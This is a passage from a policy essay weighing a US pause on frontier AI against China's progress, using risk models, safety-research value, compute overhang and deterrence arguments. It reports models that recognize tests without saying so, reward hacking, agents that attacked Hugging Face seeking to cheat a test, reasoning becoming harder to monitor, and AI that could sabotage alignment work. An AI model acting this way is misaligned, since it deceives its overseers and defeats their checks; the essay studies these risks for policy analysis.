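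The best time to pause also depends on how long the takeoff lasts. In the 36-month case, it is about 15 months after AI automates coding. In the 18-month case, the United States should pause at once, because by month 15 its companies would have only three months of takeoff left, and those months would hold most of the danger. A government would have to choose the date before it knew how long the takeoff would last.

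## What safety researchers could do with the extra time

An extra year lowers the risk of catastrophe only if researchers learn something that makes later AI systems safer and their developers use it. Nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the risk. Gan assumes that each month of research at its usual scale removes 8.3% of all later danger, a figure he chose so that his model would match the AI Futures Project's estimates. If research removes less than that, a pause would reduce the risk by less than his model predicts.

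### What a month of research is worth

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* includes a formula for the value of pausing a single laboratory for a month:

*value of a month = m × A − w*

*A* is the total danger still ahead, *m* is roughly the share of it that a month of research removes, and *w* is the danger of keeping the current model in use for another month. Danger adds up over time, and a total of *H* corresponds to a 1 − e^(−H) chance of catastrophe, so a 75% chance corresponds to a total of 1.386.

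At the start of the takeoff period, *m* is 0.086, *A* is 1.386 and *w* is only 0.002. A month's pause then removes 0.117 from the total, and its benefit is about fifty times its harm. The value of a pause falls as models get stronger, and it turns negative 15.9 months into an 18-month takeoff. By then the model in use is very dangerous, and new knowledge has little future danger left to reduce. If the laboratory uses its freed compute for safety research, the value stays positive until month 16.7. If it sells all that compute to customers, the value turns negative at month 14.8. If researchers learn nothing, *m* is zero and a pause only prolongs the exposure.

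The table uses Gan's equations to show how much the risk after a 12-month pause depends on *m*. The pause comes at the start of the takeoff period, and the figures are for one laboratory that has a 75% risk at full speed, uses 5% of its compute for safety and adds no compute during the pause.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk after the pause |
| --- | --- |
| Twice what Gan assumes | 17% |
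| What Gan assumes | 40% |
| Half | 57% |
| A quarter | 67% |
| Zero | 76% |

An early pause can hardly raise the risk here, because the first AI that fully automates coding adds only about 0.2% a month to it. But if research is a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, the pause lowers the risk by only 8 percentage points, and the United States might use up its whole lead to achieve that.

Gan also asks what it would take to hold each of three companies to a risk of about 1.6% a month without delaying any stage of development by more than a year. Meeting the risk limit would require enough safety knowledge to cut the danger from the last model of the takeoff period by a factor of 57, or nearly six halvings. With all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17 months. If research were less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no policy could meet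 both limits. A government would have to accept more danger or a longer delay, and choose between them before it knew how productive the research was.

### What current research can deliver

Some of the most concrete recent progress is in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. A model represents information as long lists of numbers called activations, which people cannot read directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe the model's activations in words and another copy to rebuild the activations from the description. If the second copy succeeds, the description must contain much of the original information.

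Anthropic used this tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model recognized that it was being tested but did not mention it. A model that recognizes tests could behave well only during them. The tool's training does not directly reward accurate descriptions, so the researchers had to check the findings by other methods.

Reward hacking is when a model cheats to earn its reward instead of doing the task. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a clear internal signal that accompanies the cheating, and simple detectors that can pick it up as it happens. A reliable detector would already be useful, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were trying to find out how to get away with cheating on a test.

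Researchers also need time to discover which safety methods don't work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to remove hazardous knowledge about hacking from a model. Most seemed to hide the knowledge instead, and a company in a hurry could easily have relied on one of them.

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how neural networks work, which has proved difficult, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). It now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Much of this work is monitoring for misaligned behavior that a model does not put into words, and finding out why models misbehaved in past incidents. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations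 into text, but these tools are not reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues) described a similar turn toward practical problems at Google DeepMind.

During a pause of a year or so, researchers could plausibly develop better monitors and better explanations of failures, but on present evidence they probably would not find a way to show that a much more capable system is safe. This result is weaker than the one assumed in Gan's model, because a monitor that works on today's AI systems might not work on their successors.

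Lindsey also gives a good reason to want the time now, which is that models are becoming harder to monitor. Developers often check on a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A pause would delay even more opaque models while researchers improve the tools that read models' internal activations.

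More time might even revive the older ambition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argues as a working hypothesis that researchers misread early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, seemed to make sense, but after ordinary improvements to the design, 99 to 100% of them did. If he is right, researchers could come to understand large models much better than they expected, but they can't count on making that kind of discovery during a 12-month pause.

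### People, compute and the calendar

A pause frees the people and chips companies had been using to build stronger models, but safety may not improve in proportion. Gan assumes that half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated compute, because a laboratory learns something just by studying the models it already runs. He assumes the other half has diminishing returns. These are guesses too, and some kinds of research would gain more than others. The AI Futures Project notes that some safety work needs a lot of compute, either for experiments or to monitor models while they run.

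Other work takes months no matter how many chips are available. In February 2026 Anthropic set out to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, the tricks that make a model answer dangerous requests. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty program, which pays hundreds of outsiders to find jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that an automated system reached the goal on October 6, almost three months early. But the comparison used results from bounties that ran from April to September.

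That goal concerned misuse by people, not misalignment, and it was unusually easy to define. Alignment researchers seldom have such a clear test of success. If AI systems automate more of the work, the time it takes will increasingly depend on the parts that still need people or real-world evidence.

### Early months and late months

When activists called for a pause in 2023, some critics objected that it would ruin alignment research. Researchers make progress by trying a method on a model, seeing how it fails and correcting it. A pause would have confined them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which the critics thought was already fairly well aligned. The critics also pointed out that before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, researchers had no general-purpose models to study, and much of the theory they produced turned out to be of little use.

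The objection is weaker now. Amodei agrees that it applied in 2023, but he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. A pause would leave these models in use, and researchers are still learning from them. Researchers also don't always need the best models. Shone and Dunlap, for example, ran their experiments on open-weight models. The objection still holds for any dangerous behaviors that appear only in systems more capable than today's.

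A pause now may also no longer be early. Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If he is right, researchers are already close to the models they most need to study.

The AI Futures Project still expects a month late in the takeoff period to be worth more than a month now, mainly because smarter AI could help with alignment. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes a similar case about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. He expects moderate safety progress until the first AGI exists, then very rapid progress for weeks or months because researchers could study the actual system and use it in their work. He expects fast progress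 for about another year, then slower progress as researchers run out of easier problems. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then wait a few months or years before deploying it widely.

Bostrom's plan is hard to combine with an open-ended American pause, because the burst of safety progress would come after the system was built, and a Chinese developer would be the one to build it. A pause within the lead fits better, but only if the United States still had enough of a lead to wait after building the system and could prevent its theft.

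Gan compares an early 12-month pause with a late one. In both, the lab moves its research compute into safety and then resumes at its original pace. He varies how much more productive safety research becomes by the end of the takeoff period and how much early knowledge still applies to the last model. Without a pause, the risk is 75% in every case.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still applies | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
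| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting to pause helps noticeably only if stronger models make research more productive and early knowledge also goes out of date. Even then, perfect timing gains only three percentage points, and the government would have to recognize the best month when it came. How well early knowledge lasts matters much more, since losing half of it doubles the remaining risk no matter when the pause begins.

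AI might do far more than triple the productivity of safety research, which would strengthen the case for waiting to slow down. But a system that could do most alignment research could also sabotage it, so its help is useful only to the extent that researchers can trust it. A government that plans to slow down later may also never do so. The AI Futures Project worries that leaders could change their minds, or might not agree that AI has automated coding until it has passed more dangerous milestones. An early, moderate slowdown would also set a precedent and give regulators practice.

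### Compute overhang

During a pause, companies can keep buying chips and researchers can keep finding better algorithms. When the pause ends, developers can use all of these at once, and capabilities may rise faster than they would have without the pause. This stored-up potential is called a compute overhang, or just an overhang when it includes better algorithms. From 2006 to 2021, the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, even without better algorithms, a dollar would buy about sixteen times as much computing power after a ten-year pause.

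In Gan's scenario, a year's pause at the start lowers the risk even if nobody learns anything, because overhang makes progress faster afterward. Waiting adds 0.028 to the total danger, but the faster progress subtracts 0.201, and the chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points.

However, his model adds no danger for speed itself. The AI Futures Project warns that compute left unused under an international agreement could cause a very fast takeoff when the agreement ends. Bostrom lists this overhang among the ways a pause could backfire, and adds that the world would have missed the chance to adapt to weaker systems first.

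Their worry seems more realistic than Gan's assumption. Even at normal full speed, AI in his scenario crosses the more dangerous half of the takeoff period in about three months. METR published its report on the Hugging Face attack about five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack, and METR called its investigation brief. If progress were several times faster, a company could train a much stronger model before anyone understood what had gone wrong with the last one.

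A laboratory could avoid the rush by restarting at its old pace. After a year of growth in compute, it would need only 12.5% of its chips to follow its original path, instead of 50%, and could use the rest for safety or customers. Putting every spare chip into safety, during the pause and afterward, would leave customers without service for 30 months. The risk would fall to 2% if the research is as productive as Gan assumes, or to 8% if it is 31% less productive.

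Restarting slowly also uses up more of the lead. The American companies would finish a year later than without a pause, instead of about five months later if they used all their new chips. With China close behind, they would have a strong reason to hurry. But the overhang from a unilateral pause would be smaller than from a long treaty, because the United States could not safely stop for as long.

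### The cost of waiting

A delay also postpones the benefits of advanced AI. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could eventually cure the diseases and slow the aging that kill most of them. He compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. If people today have 40 years left on average but would have 1,400 with superintelligent medicine, building it at once raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

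That figure compares building superintelligence now with never building it. A pause only has to lower the risk of catastrophe enough to make up for the delay. In Bostrom's simplest model, everyone has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, so waiting a year reduces the expected benefit by about 2.5%. If the risk of catastrophe is 75%, waiting is worthwhile when it lowers the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. If the risk is 25%, the threshold is about 2 points. Safety research at a quarter of Gan's assumed productivity would lower the risk by 8 points, well above the 0.6 needed in the first case.

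The harm from delay is thus a better argument against a long pause than against a productive first year. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the risk starts very high and safety progress is slow. When the initial risk is low, he usually recommends launching as soon as possible. Very slow safety progress can also favor an early launch, because people gain little by waiting and may die in the meantime.

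Bostrom's calculations in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* count only people alive today. In a note to the online version, he says he had planned a second analysis aimed at minimizing existential risk but set it aside. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept a longer delay for a smaller reduction in risk. How much the world would lose from a unilateral American pause also depends on how well the pause works. If China built the same system a month later than the Americans would have, the pause would delay the system's benefits by only a month and give safety researchers only that month of extra time.

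### Whether China would use the results

Chinese developers could use much of this research without anyone's permission. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present the J++ lens, a tool that shows the concepts a model is working with partway through its calculations. They released the code and a demonstration on Qwen, a model made by Alibaba. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also published their training code and ready-made versions of their tool for popular open models.

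Safety methods have spread this way before. Alignment researchers did much to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It became a standard way to train chatbots in both the United States and China because it made the products better. A detector for reward hacking might spread for the same reason, since customers don't want an agent that fakes its work. Companies would be less willing to adopt methods that use a lot of compute or delay a release, especially if they are short of chips. American export controls could make this worse by leaving Chinese developers with less compute for monitoring.

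The United States could increase the flow of safety research by adopting the publishing rule that the AI Futures Project proposes. The group admits that companies might then keep their best code and algorithms out of safety experiments, which would make the results less relevant to frontier systems. It would therefore start with about 5% of compute, allow exceptions for secrets such as a model's design, and raise the share to perhaps 25% once the rules worked.

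Publishing can also bring dangerous AI sooner, because research that makes models more reliable can make them more capable too. Even a pure safety improvement could backfire if a developer treated it as permission to move faster. But these effects would have to be large to outweigh the benefit of publishing, because in Gan's two-country model an American pause achieves little if Chinese AI stays dangerous and China ignores the American findings.

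The longer an open-ended pause lasted, the harder this transfer would become. Once China took the lead, its developers would be applying methods that Americans had tested only on weaker models. American researchers could keep up by studying the newest Chinese systems, but only if Chinese companies published the weights or gave the researchers access.

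## What a Chinese lead would mean for the balance of power

Many opponents of an open-ended pause would accept that it might gain time, but their main objection is that China would use that time to become the stronger power, perhaps for good. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei making this argument in September. Even if Chinese developers avoided alignment failures, Amodei wrote, they would "be in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. He concluded that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. The objection therefore applies mainly to a pause that continues after China has caught up.

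The Trump administration takes a harder line. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won, according to *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes the president: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), collects similar statements. Vice President Vance fears that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Some Democrats share the worry. Chuck Schumer, their Senate leader, has said that a country behind China in AI would fall behind everywhere.

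These statements combine several claims that could be true or false separately. A lead in AI would give China lasting dominance only if four things happened.

1. China builds better models than anyone else.
2. It turns them into better weapons, cyberattacks and research before other countries can respond.
3. The resulting advantage is large enough to overcome American defenses, including nuclear weapons.
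4. China keeps the advantage permanently.

China could gain a great deal of power even if it never overcame the American nuclear deterrent. But the strongest statements, such as Bessent's, make sense only if all four are likely.

### From better models to military strength

Anthropic's May paper on 2028 gives the fullest account of how a lead in AI becomes power. Anthropic expects armed forces to deploy new AI abilities "in weeks, not years". The Chinese military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic also thinks AI will speed up research on chips, biotechnology and advanced materials, so a lead in models would extend to other technologies that matter for security.

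Its best evidence concerns hacking. With help from Claude Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to find those bugs and break into American systems before anyone fixed them. A country could gain this kind of advantage very quickly because it doesn't require factories.

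Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, thinks other parts of the argument skip too many steps. He asks which abilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. Even with a better model, someone has to obtain the minerals for drones, build the factories, train the units and move the equipment to where the fighting is. McDonald likewise argues in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* that the ability to deploy AI at scale matters far more than having the best model.

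History gives this view some support. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites research on earlier general-purpose technologies that found AI advances rather unlikely to turn quickly into military dominance. On that account, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. The United States has also led in AI for years without being able to dominate China. But that record is weak evidence about a period in which AI improves much faster, because a lead of the same number of months would then mean a much larger gap in ability.

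The importance of factories should only partly reassure supporters of an American pause. China is the larger manufacturer, so a Chinese lead in models would add to its existing advantage, while an American lead helps offset it. On the other hand, if factories matter most, China could gain ground even while American models stayed ahead. The more military power depends on manufacturing, the less an American pause would shift the balance of power in either direction.

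A Chinese lead would probably also be small at first. Suppose China's own research runs at a fifth of the old American pace, as in Gan's example of a 12-month catch-up time. A year after catching up, China would be ahead by about two and a half months of progress at the old American pace, or four months if its research ran at a third of that pace. During the year or so before China caught up, the United States would still have the better models and could use them to repair its own software. But China's lead would keep growing as long as the United States stood still, and it could grow quickly once AI was doing most of the research. An open-ended pause that lasted until China built superintelligence would leave the United States defending itself with models many years out of date.

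### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter China

A country with a secure nuclear arsenal is very hard to conquer, however good its enemy's drones are. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) therefore distinguishes two kinds of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could project power widely and subdue its rivals, but nuclear deterrence would still work. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could defeat even nuclear-armed rivals and do what it liked with them.

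In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman point out that superintelligence would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation to give another country a strategic monopoly. If advanced AI instead spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading country would not necessarily gain a decisive advantage, they argue. Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher, is much more confident, predicting that the advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents" and that a lead of "mere months" could be enough, as quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025).

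Analysts have suggested that AI might defeat a nuclear deterrent by helping a country find submarines and mobile missile launchers, build a missile defense that lets nothing through, or disable the systems that transmit launch orders. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could thwart such attempts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Arbel and Tokson note that many American, Russian and Chinese nuclear systems are not connected to networks, which makes them hard to hack. An attacker would also need near-perfect success, because a single surviving American submarine could destroy many Chinese cities.

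But submarines take a long time to change. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the new Columbia class. Construction of the first boat formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the navy plans to use the class until late in the century. If AI greatly sped up science, China might find ways to defeat these submarines faster than the United States could modify them. The United States could use AI to help look for the submarines' weaknesses, but if it had paused, its models would be less capable than China's.

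Nuclear deterrence is therefore a good reason to doubt that China could dominate the United States with a lead of a few months. It is a much weaker reason if China has superintelligence and America has only the models it had when it stopped. Deterrence also does little to prevent losses that don't threaten national survival. An American president would be very unlikely to start a nuclear war over a cyberattack on the power grid, and might not start one over a blockade of Taiwan. China could become much more powerful than the United States in Asia without doing anything likely to provoke a nuclear response.

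### How long a lead would last

Arbel and Tokson argue that AI competition is not a race in the ordinary sense because it has no finish line. The space race had an obvious end when Americans landed on the Moon, but a country that builds the best AI this year still has to compete next year. To win permanently, it would have to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research or frighten it into lasting submission. Anthropic also says that the word "race" can falsely suggest a finish line.

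Arbel and Tokson expect leads to be short mainly because knowledge spreads to competitors. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Ideas have also traveled from China to the United States. Meta reportedly set up engineering "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had built R1. If China took the lead, American companies could copy Chinese ones, though private Chinese models would be harder to learn from.

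Some military and industrial leads have lasted for decades. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet chipmaking machines, which depend on large investments and on manufacturing skills that are hard to write down. They think AI is different because it spreads through papers, hiring and access to models. AI models do spread this way, but a Chinese lead in mass-producing AI-controlled drones or robots might be much more like the lead in chipmaking machines.

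They think economic leads are even less secure. Customers can switch models when a better or cheaper one appears, and AI products have few of the network effects that keep people on social media because their friends use it. Bessent's fear that China might "pull away" is hard to reconcile with such a market. Anthropic worries more about the data centers other countries use to run AI, which are harder to replace. It describes a future in which Huawei and Alibaba win much of the world market with cheap, adequate systems even though American models are slightly better. A lead in models would not prevent that outcome, so a pause should not be blamed entirely for it.

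The strongest case for a permanent lead is that recursive self-improvement might put the leader out of reach. Arbel and Tokson doubt this because technologies usually bring diminishing returns, and chips, electricity and industrial capacity would limit how fast AI improves. A follower would start to catch up once its own AI systems began improving themselves.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have other reasons for doubt. They suggest that a lead of one level on a scale of AI capability might not be enough for dominance, and that a country might need to be at level 30 while its rival is at level 15. A rival could prevent such a gap by stealing the leader's models or sabotaging its data centers. And if AI improved explosively, its developers would be more likely to lose control of it, in which case no country would dominate. They do not consider these reasons conclusive, because better security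 could stop theft and sabotage.

All these replies assume that the country behind is trying to catch up. They help the case for a temporary pause, since American companies could restart if China pulled ahead and would probably have far more compute when they did. They support an open-ended pause much less, because even if American spies stole a better Chinese model, the United States would have to end its pause to develop it further. Arbel and Tokson do not recommend stopping AI development either. They think an American lead is worth having, like a lead in any other important industry, but not worth abandoning ordinary regulation for. Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

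### Whether staying ahead could cause a war

Anthropic expects a large American advantage to deter aggression. But China's leaders might see the advantage as a threat to their survival and attack before it became permanent. Bauschard cites FP Analytics, which warned in a 2025 report that Beijing might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort if it believed American companies were close to AGI.

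*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Dung, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and the political scientist Matthew Rendall, gives reasons to think such an attack unlikely. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. An attack might not end the rival's program, and it is hard to imagine a government bombing a nuclear power's data centers over an activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and evidence of an intelligence explosion in a rival's laboratories would be much more alarming than a theory about one. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* raises the possibility that leaders would consider the loss of sovereignty worse than nuclear war. If they did, the threat of retaliation might not stop them.

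The same reasoning applies when China is ahead. If the American government believed nothing else would matter after a Chinese victory, it would have a strong motive to sabotage or attack Chinese data centers. By handing China the lead, an open-ended pause could merely change which government was frightened enough to start a war. The United States could lower this danger by making clear that it would resume development if China pulled far ahead, but then the pause would no longer be open-ended.

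A close contest is also dangerous because governments cannot measure AI capabilities as easily as they can count missiles, so both sides might go to war expecting to win. In Perry World House's collection of papers *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the danger comes largely from a long period of such uncertainty before AGI arrives. A slowdown would lengthen that period, which counts against it. But Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that rushing leads developers to cut corners and could cause accidents or violent conflict.

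None of these writers can test their predictions, and their arguments support different conclusions. The risk of war is a good reason not to seek an overwhelming American lead as fast as possible, but it is not clearly a reason to let China take the lead.

### The case against racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is usually against a country's own interests. By racing, they mean developing AI mainly to reach AGI before anyone else. A country that develops AI at a moderate speed is not racing, so their argument is not a case for stopping AI development.

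The paper starts with the view it opposes and scores each outcome for one of two countries. It then lowers the score for both countries racing, because that makes catastrophes such as an AI takeover or a nuclear war more likely. It also lowers the score for only one country racing, because that country may fail to gain a decisive advantage.

| Outcome for one country | Score on the pro-racing view | After counting the dangers of a race | After also doubting a decisive advantage |
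| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It races and its rival does not | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Its rival races and it does not | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the order of the scores is meant to matter. On the pro-racing view, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In the last column, a country gains nothing by racing if it expects its rival to hold back.

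These scores are a weak argument for holding back alone. If there is any chance that the rival will race, racing still has the higher expected score, since 1 is more than 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that cooperation brings further benefits and that restraint makes a rival less likely to race. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival will race no matter what. An open-ended pause while China races is the outcome in the bottom row, which has the worst score in every column. RAND, a research organization, also weighs the benefit of being first against the risk of catastrophe in a model, and its results suggest that countries will continue to have incentives to speed up.

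Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that human extinction could be much worse than domination by a rival, so the bottom row might not be the worst outcome. Whether that is reason enough for the United States to stop depends partly on how bad Chinese dominance would be.

### How bad Chinese dominance would be

Anthropic argues that AI could make authoritarian rule far harder to escape. Dictators have always depended on people who can refuse to watch, arrest and punish others. AI could do much of this work and need not refuse. Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring in Xinjiang, and China has exported such technology to other autocracies. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* quotes Amodei's fear of a "global totalitarian dictatorship", in which the state could see everything anyone did or said.

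The Chinese government can use models slightly behind the frontier to control its own citizens, and an American lead would not stop it. With a lead, China might also extend its control to other countries or help other governments impose similar systems.

Chinese dominance would be worse in expectation than American dominance, because the United States would at least begin with elections, independent courts and a free press, which China lacks. How much worse is a matter of judgment. Some people think the difference would be small, because whoever controlled superintelligence in the United States could also use it to hold on to power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* similarly warns that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home. The danger is real, since elections and courts might not restrain a president or a company with that much power.

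People who most fear Chinese rule will accept almost any risk to prevent it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a warning from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang about the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who reasoned this way about AI might tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of it.

### Weighing dominance against catastrophe

A simple formula shows how these judgments combine. Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value, and *q* the chance that China gains lasting dominance if there is no catastrophe. Let *v* be the worth of a world under Chinese dominance, compared with 1 for the alternative and 0 for catastrophe. The expected value of a policy is then

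*value = (1 − p) × (1 − q × (1 − v))*

The first part is the chance of avoiding catastrophe. The second is the average value of the world if we avoid it, minus the loss from possible Chinese dominance.

Suppose that racing carries a 30% chance of catastrophe and a 20% chance of Chinese dominance, while an open-ended pause lowers the chance of catastrophe to 20% and raises the chance of Chinese dominance to 60%. All the numbers in this example are invented.

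| Worth of Chinese dominance (*v*) | Value of racing | Value of pausing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (as bad as catastrophe) | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 1 (as good as the alternative) | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The two policies are equally good when *v* is about 0.71. Two people who agree about every risk could still disagree about the pause if one thinks Chinese dominance would destroy half the value of the future and the other thinks it would destroy a fifth.

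Because *v* is a comparison, it also depends on how good people expect the future to be without Chinese dominance. Suppose an ideal future is worth 1 and Chinese dominance is worth 0.4. If the future without Chinese dominance is worth 0.8, *v* is 0.5 and racing is better. If that future is worth only 0.5 because American leaders would be likely to abuse superintelligence, *v* is 0.8 and pausing is better.

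The next table changes one assumption at a time. A lower break-even means a pause is worthwhile even for people who think worse of Chinese dominance.

| Change to the example | *v* above which pausing is better |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.71 |
| The pause lowers the risk of catastrophe only to 28% | 0.93 |
| The pause lowers the risk of catastrophe to 10% | 0.50 |
| The pause raises the chance of Chinese dominance only to 40% | 0.44 |
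| The pause raises the chance of Chinese dominance only to 30% | 0 |

The last row resembles a pause within the U.S. lead, which might raise the chance of Chinese dominance only slightly. In that case, pausing is at least as good as racing, even for someone who thinks Chinese dominance would be as bad as catastrophe.

The chance of dominance also depends on whether a lead is decisive. The figures of 20% and 60% would follow if China had a one-in-three chance of leading when it mattered in a race, was certain to lead after an American stop, and had a 60% chance of turning a lead into lasting dominance. If Arbel and Tokson's doubts lowered that last chance to 30%, the break-even would fall from 0.71 to 0.41. If it were below about 18%, pausing would be better at any *v* from 0 to 1. Whether a lead lasts can therefore matter as much as how bad Chinese rule would be.

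People who think AI is extremely dangerous may not need to settle either question. The AI Futures Project illustrates its risk cap with a reduction in the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. If a pause could achieve that, it would be better than racing even if it raised the chance of Chinese dominance from 20% to 60% and Chinese dominance were worth nothing. But that reduction assumes that the United States stays ahead. In an open-ended pause, *p* would have to include the risk from Chinese AI. If Chinese developers were so much less careful that the pause did not lower *p* at all, racing would be better for anyone who thought Chinese dominance even slightly worse than the alternative.

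## Whether China would develop AI less carefully

The safety objection to an open-ended American pause is that someone else would build dangerous AI anyway and might be less careful. A pause that ends while the United States is still ahead could instead leave China so close behind that neither country has time to be careful when it matters most.

Chinese companies publish less about safety than the leading American ones, and some Chinese models have had weaker safeguards in tests. But China has more binding national rules for developers than the United States, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were American.

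### How an early pause could waste a lead

A lead gives a developer time to use later. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and, close to the dangerous level, discover that their newest model behaves well only when it recognizes a test. They could stop for several months to fix the problem and still be ahead when they restarted. If they had already used most of the lead on an earlier pause, they would face the same problem with a rival right behind them, and they might settle for a quick patch. On this argument, the United States should save this spare time, or slack, until caution matters most. Carl Shulman's doubts about a pause rest on the same reasoning.

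The argument assumes that a lost lead can't be regained. Gan's simple catch-up formula implies that much of it would be, because a close follower has little to copy. In his example, a six-month pause shrinks a six-month lead to just under two months. If American companies then resumed at their old pace, the lead would recover to about four months after half a year and about five after a full year.

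A pause would therefore waste little slack if it ended years before AI reached the dangerous level, and most of it if it ended just before. Nobody knows how close to that level a pause in 2027 would end. How much of its lead the U.S. regained afterward would also depend on how much China relies on American work. If Chinese developers could match the American pace without help, the U.S. would regain none of it.

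A lead in AI is useful only if the leader uses it to improve safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approach certain danger levels, with some citing competitors as the reason. A government that preserves its lead so that it can slow down at a critical moment may find its companies unwilling to do so.

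### What the companies publish

For the same index, seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026. The table leaves out the French company Mistral, which came last.

| Company | Country | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | U.S. | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | U.S. | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | U.S. | C | C | D |
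| Meta | U.S. | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | U.S. | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | F | F |

The three leading American companies are well ahead on the index, but xAI scored below two of the Chinese companies, and the experts found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. How careful the leading American company would be therefore depends a lot on which company it is. The index omits Moonshot, which makes the strongest Chinese open-weight models.

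The grades partly measure openness, so a company that tests its models thoroughly in private gets little credit. None of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework, a policy on which dangers a company tests for and what it does if it finds them, and only Z.ai answered the institute's survey.

China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports a similar lack of disclosure. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models released by nine Chinese companies since 2021. It could match published safety results to only 31 of them, and nine of those models had results by launch day. The count must include many old and minor models, so the share might be higher among the best ones.

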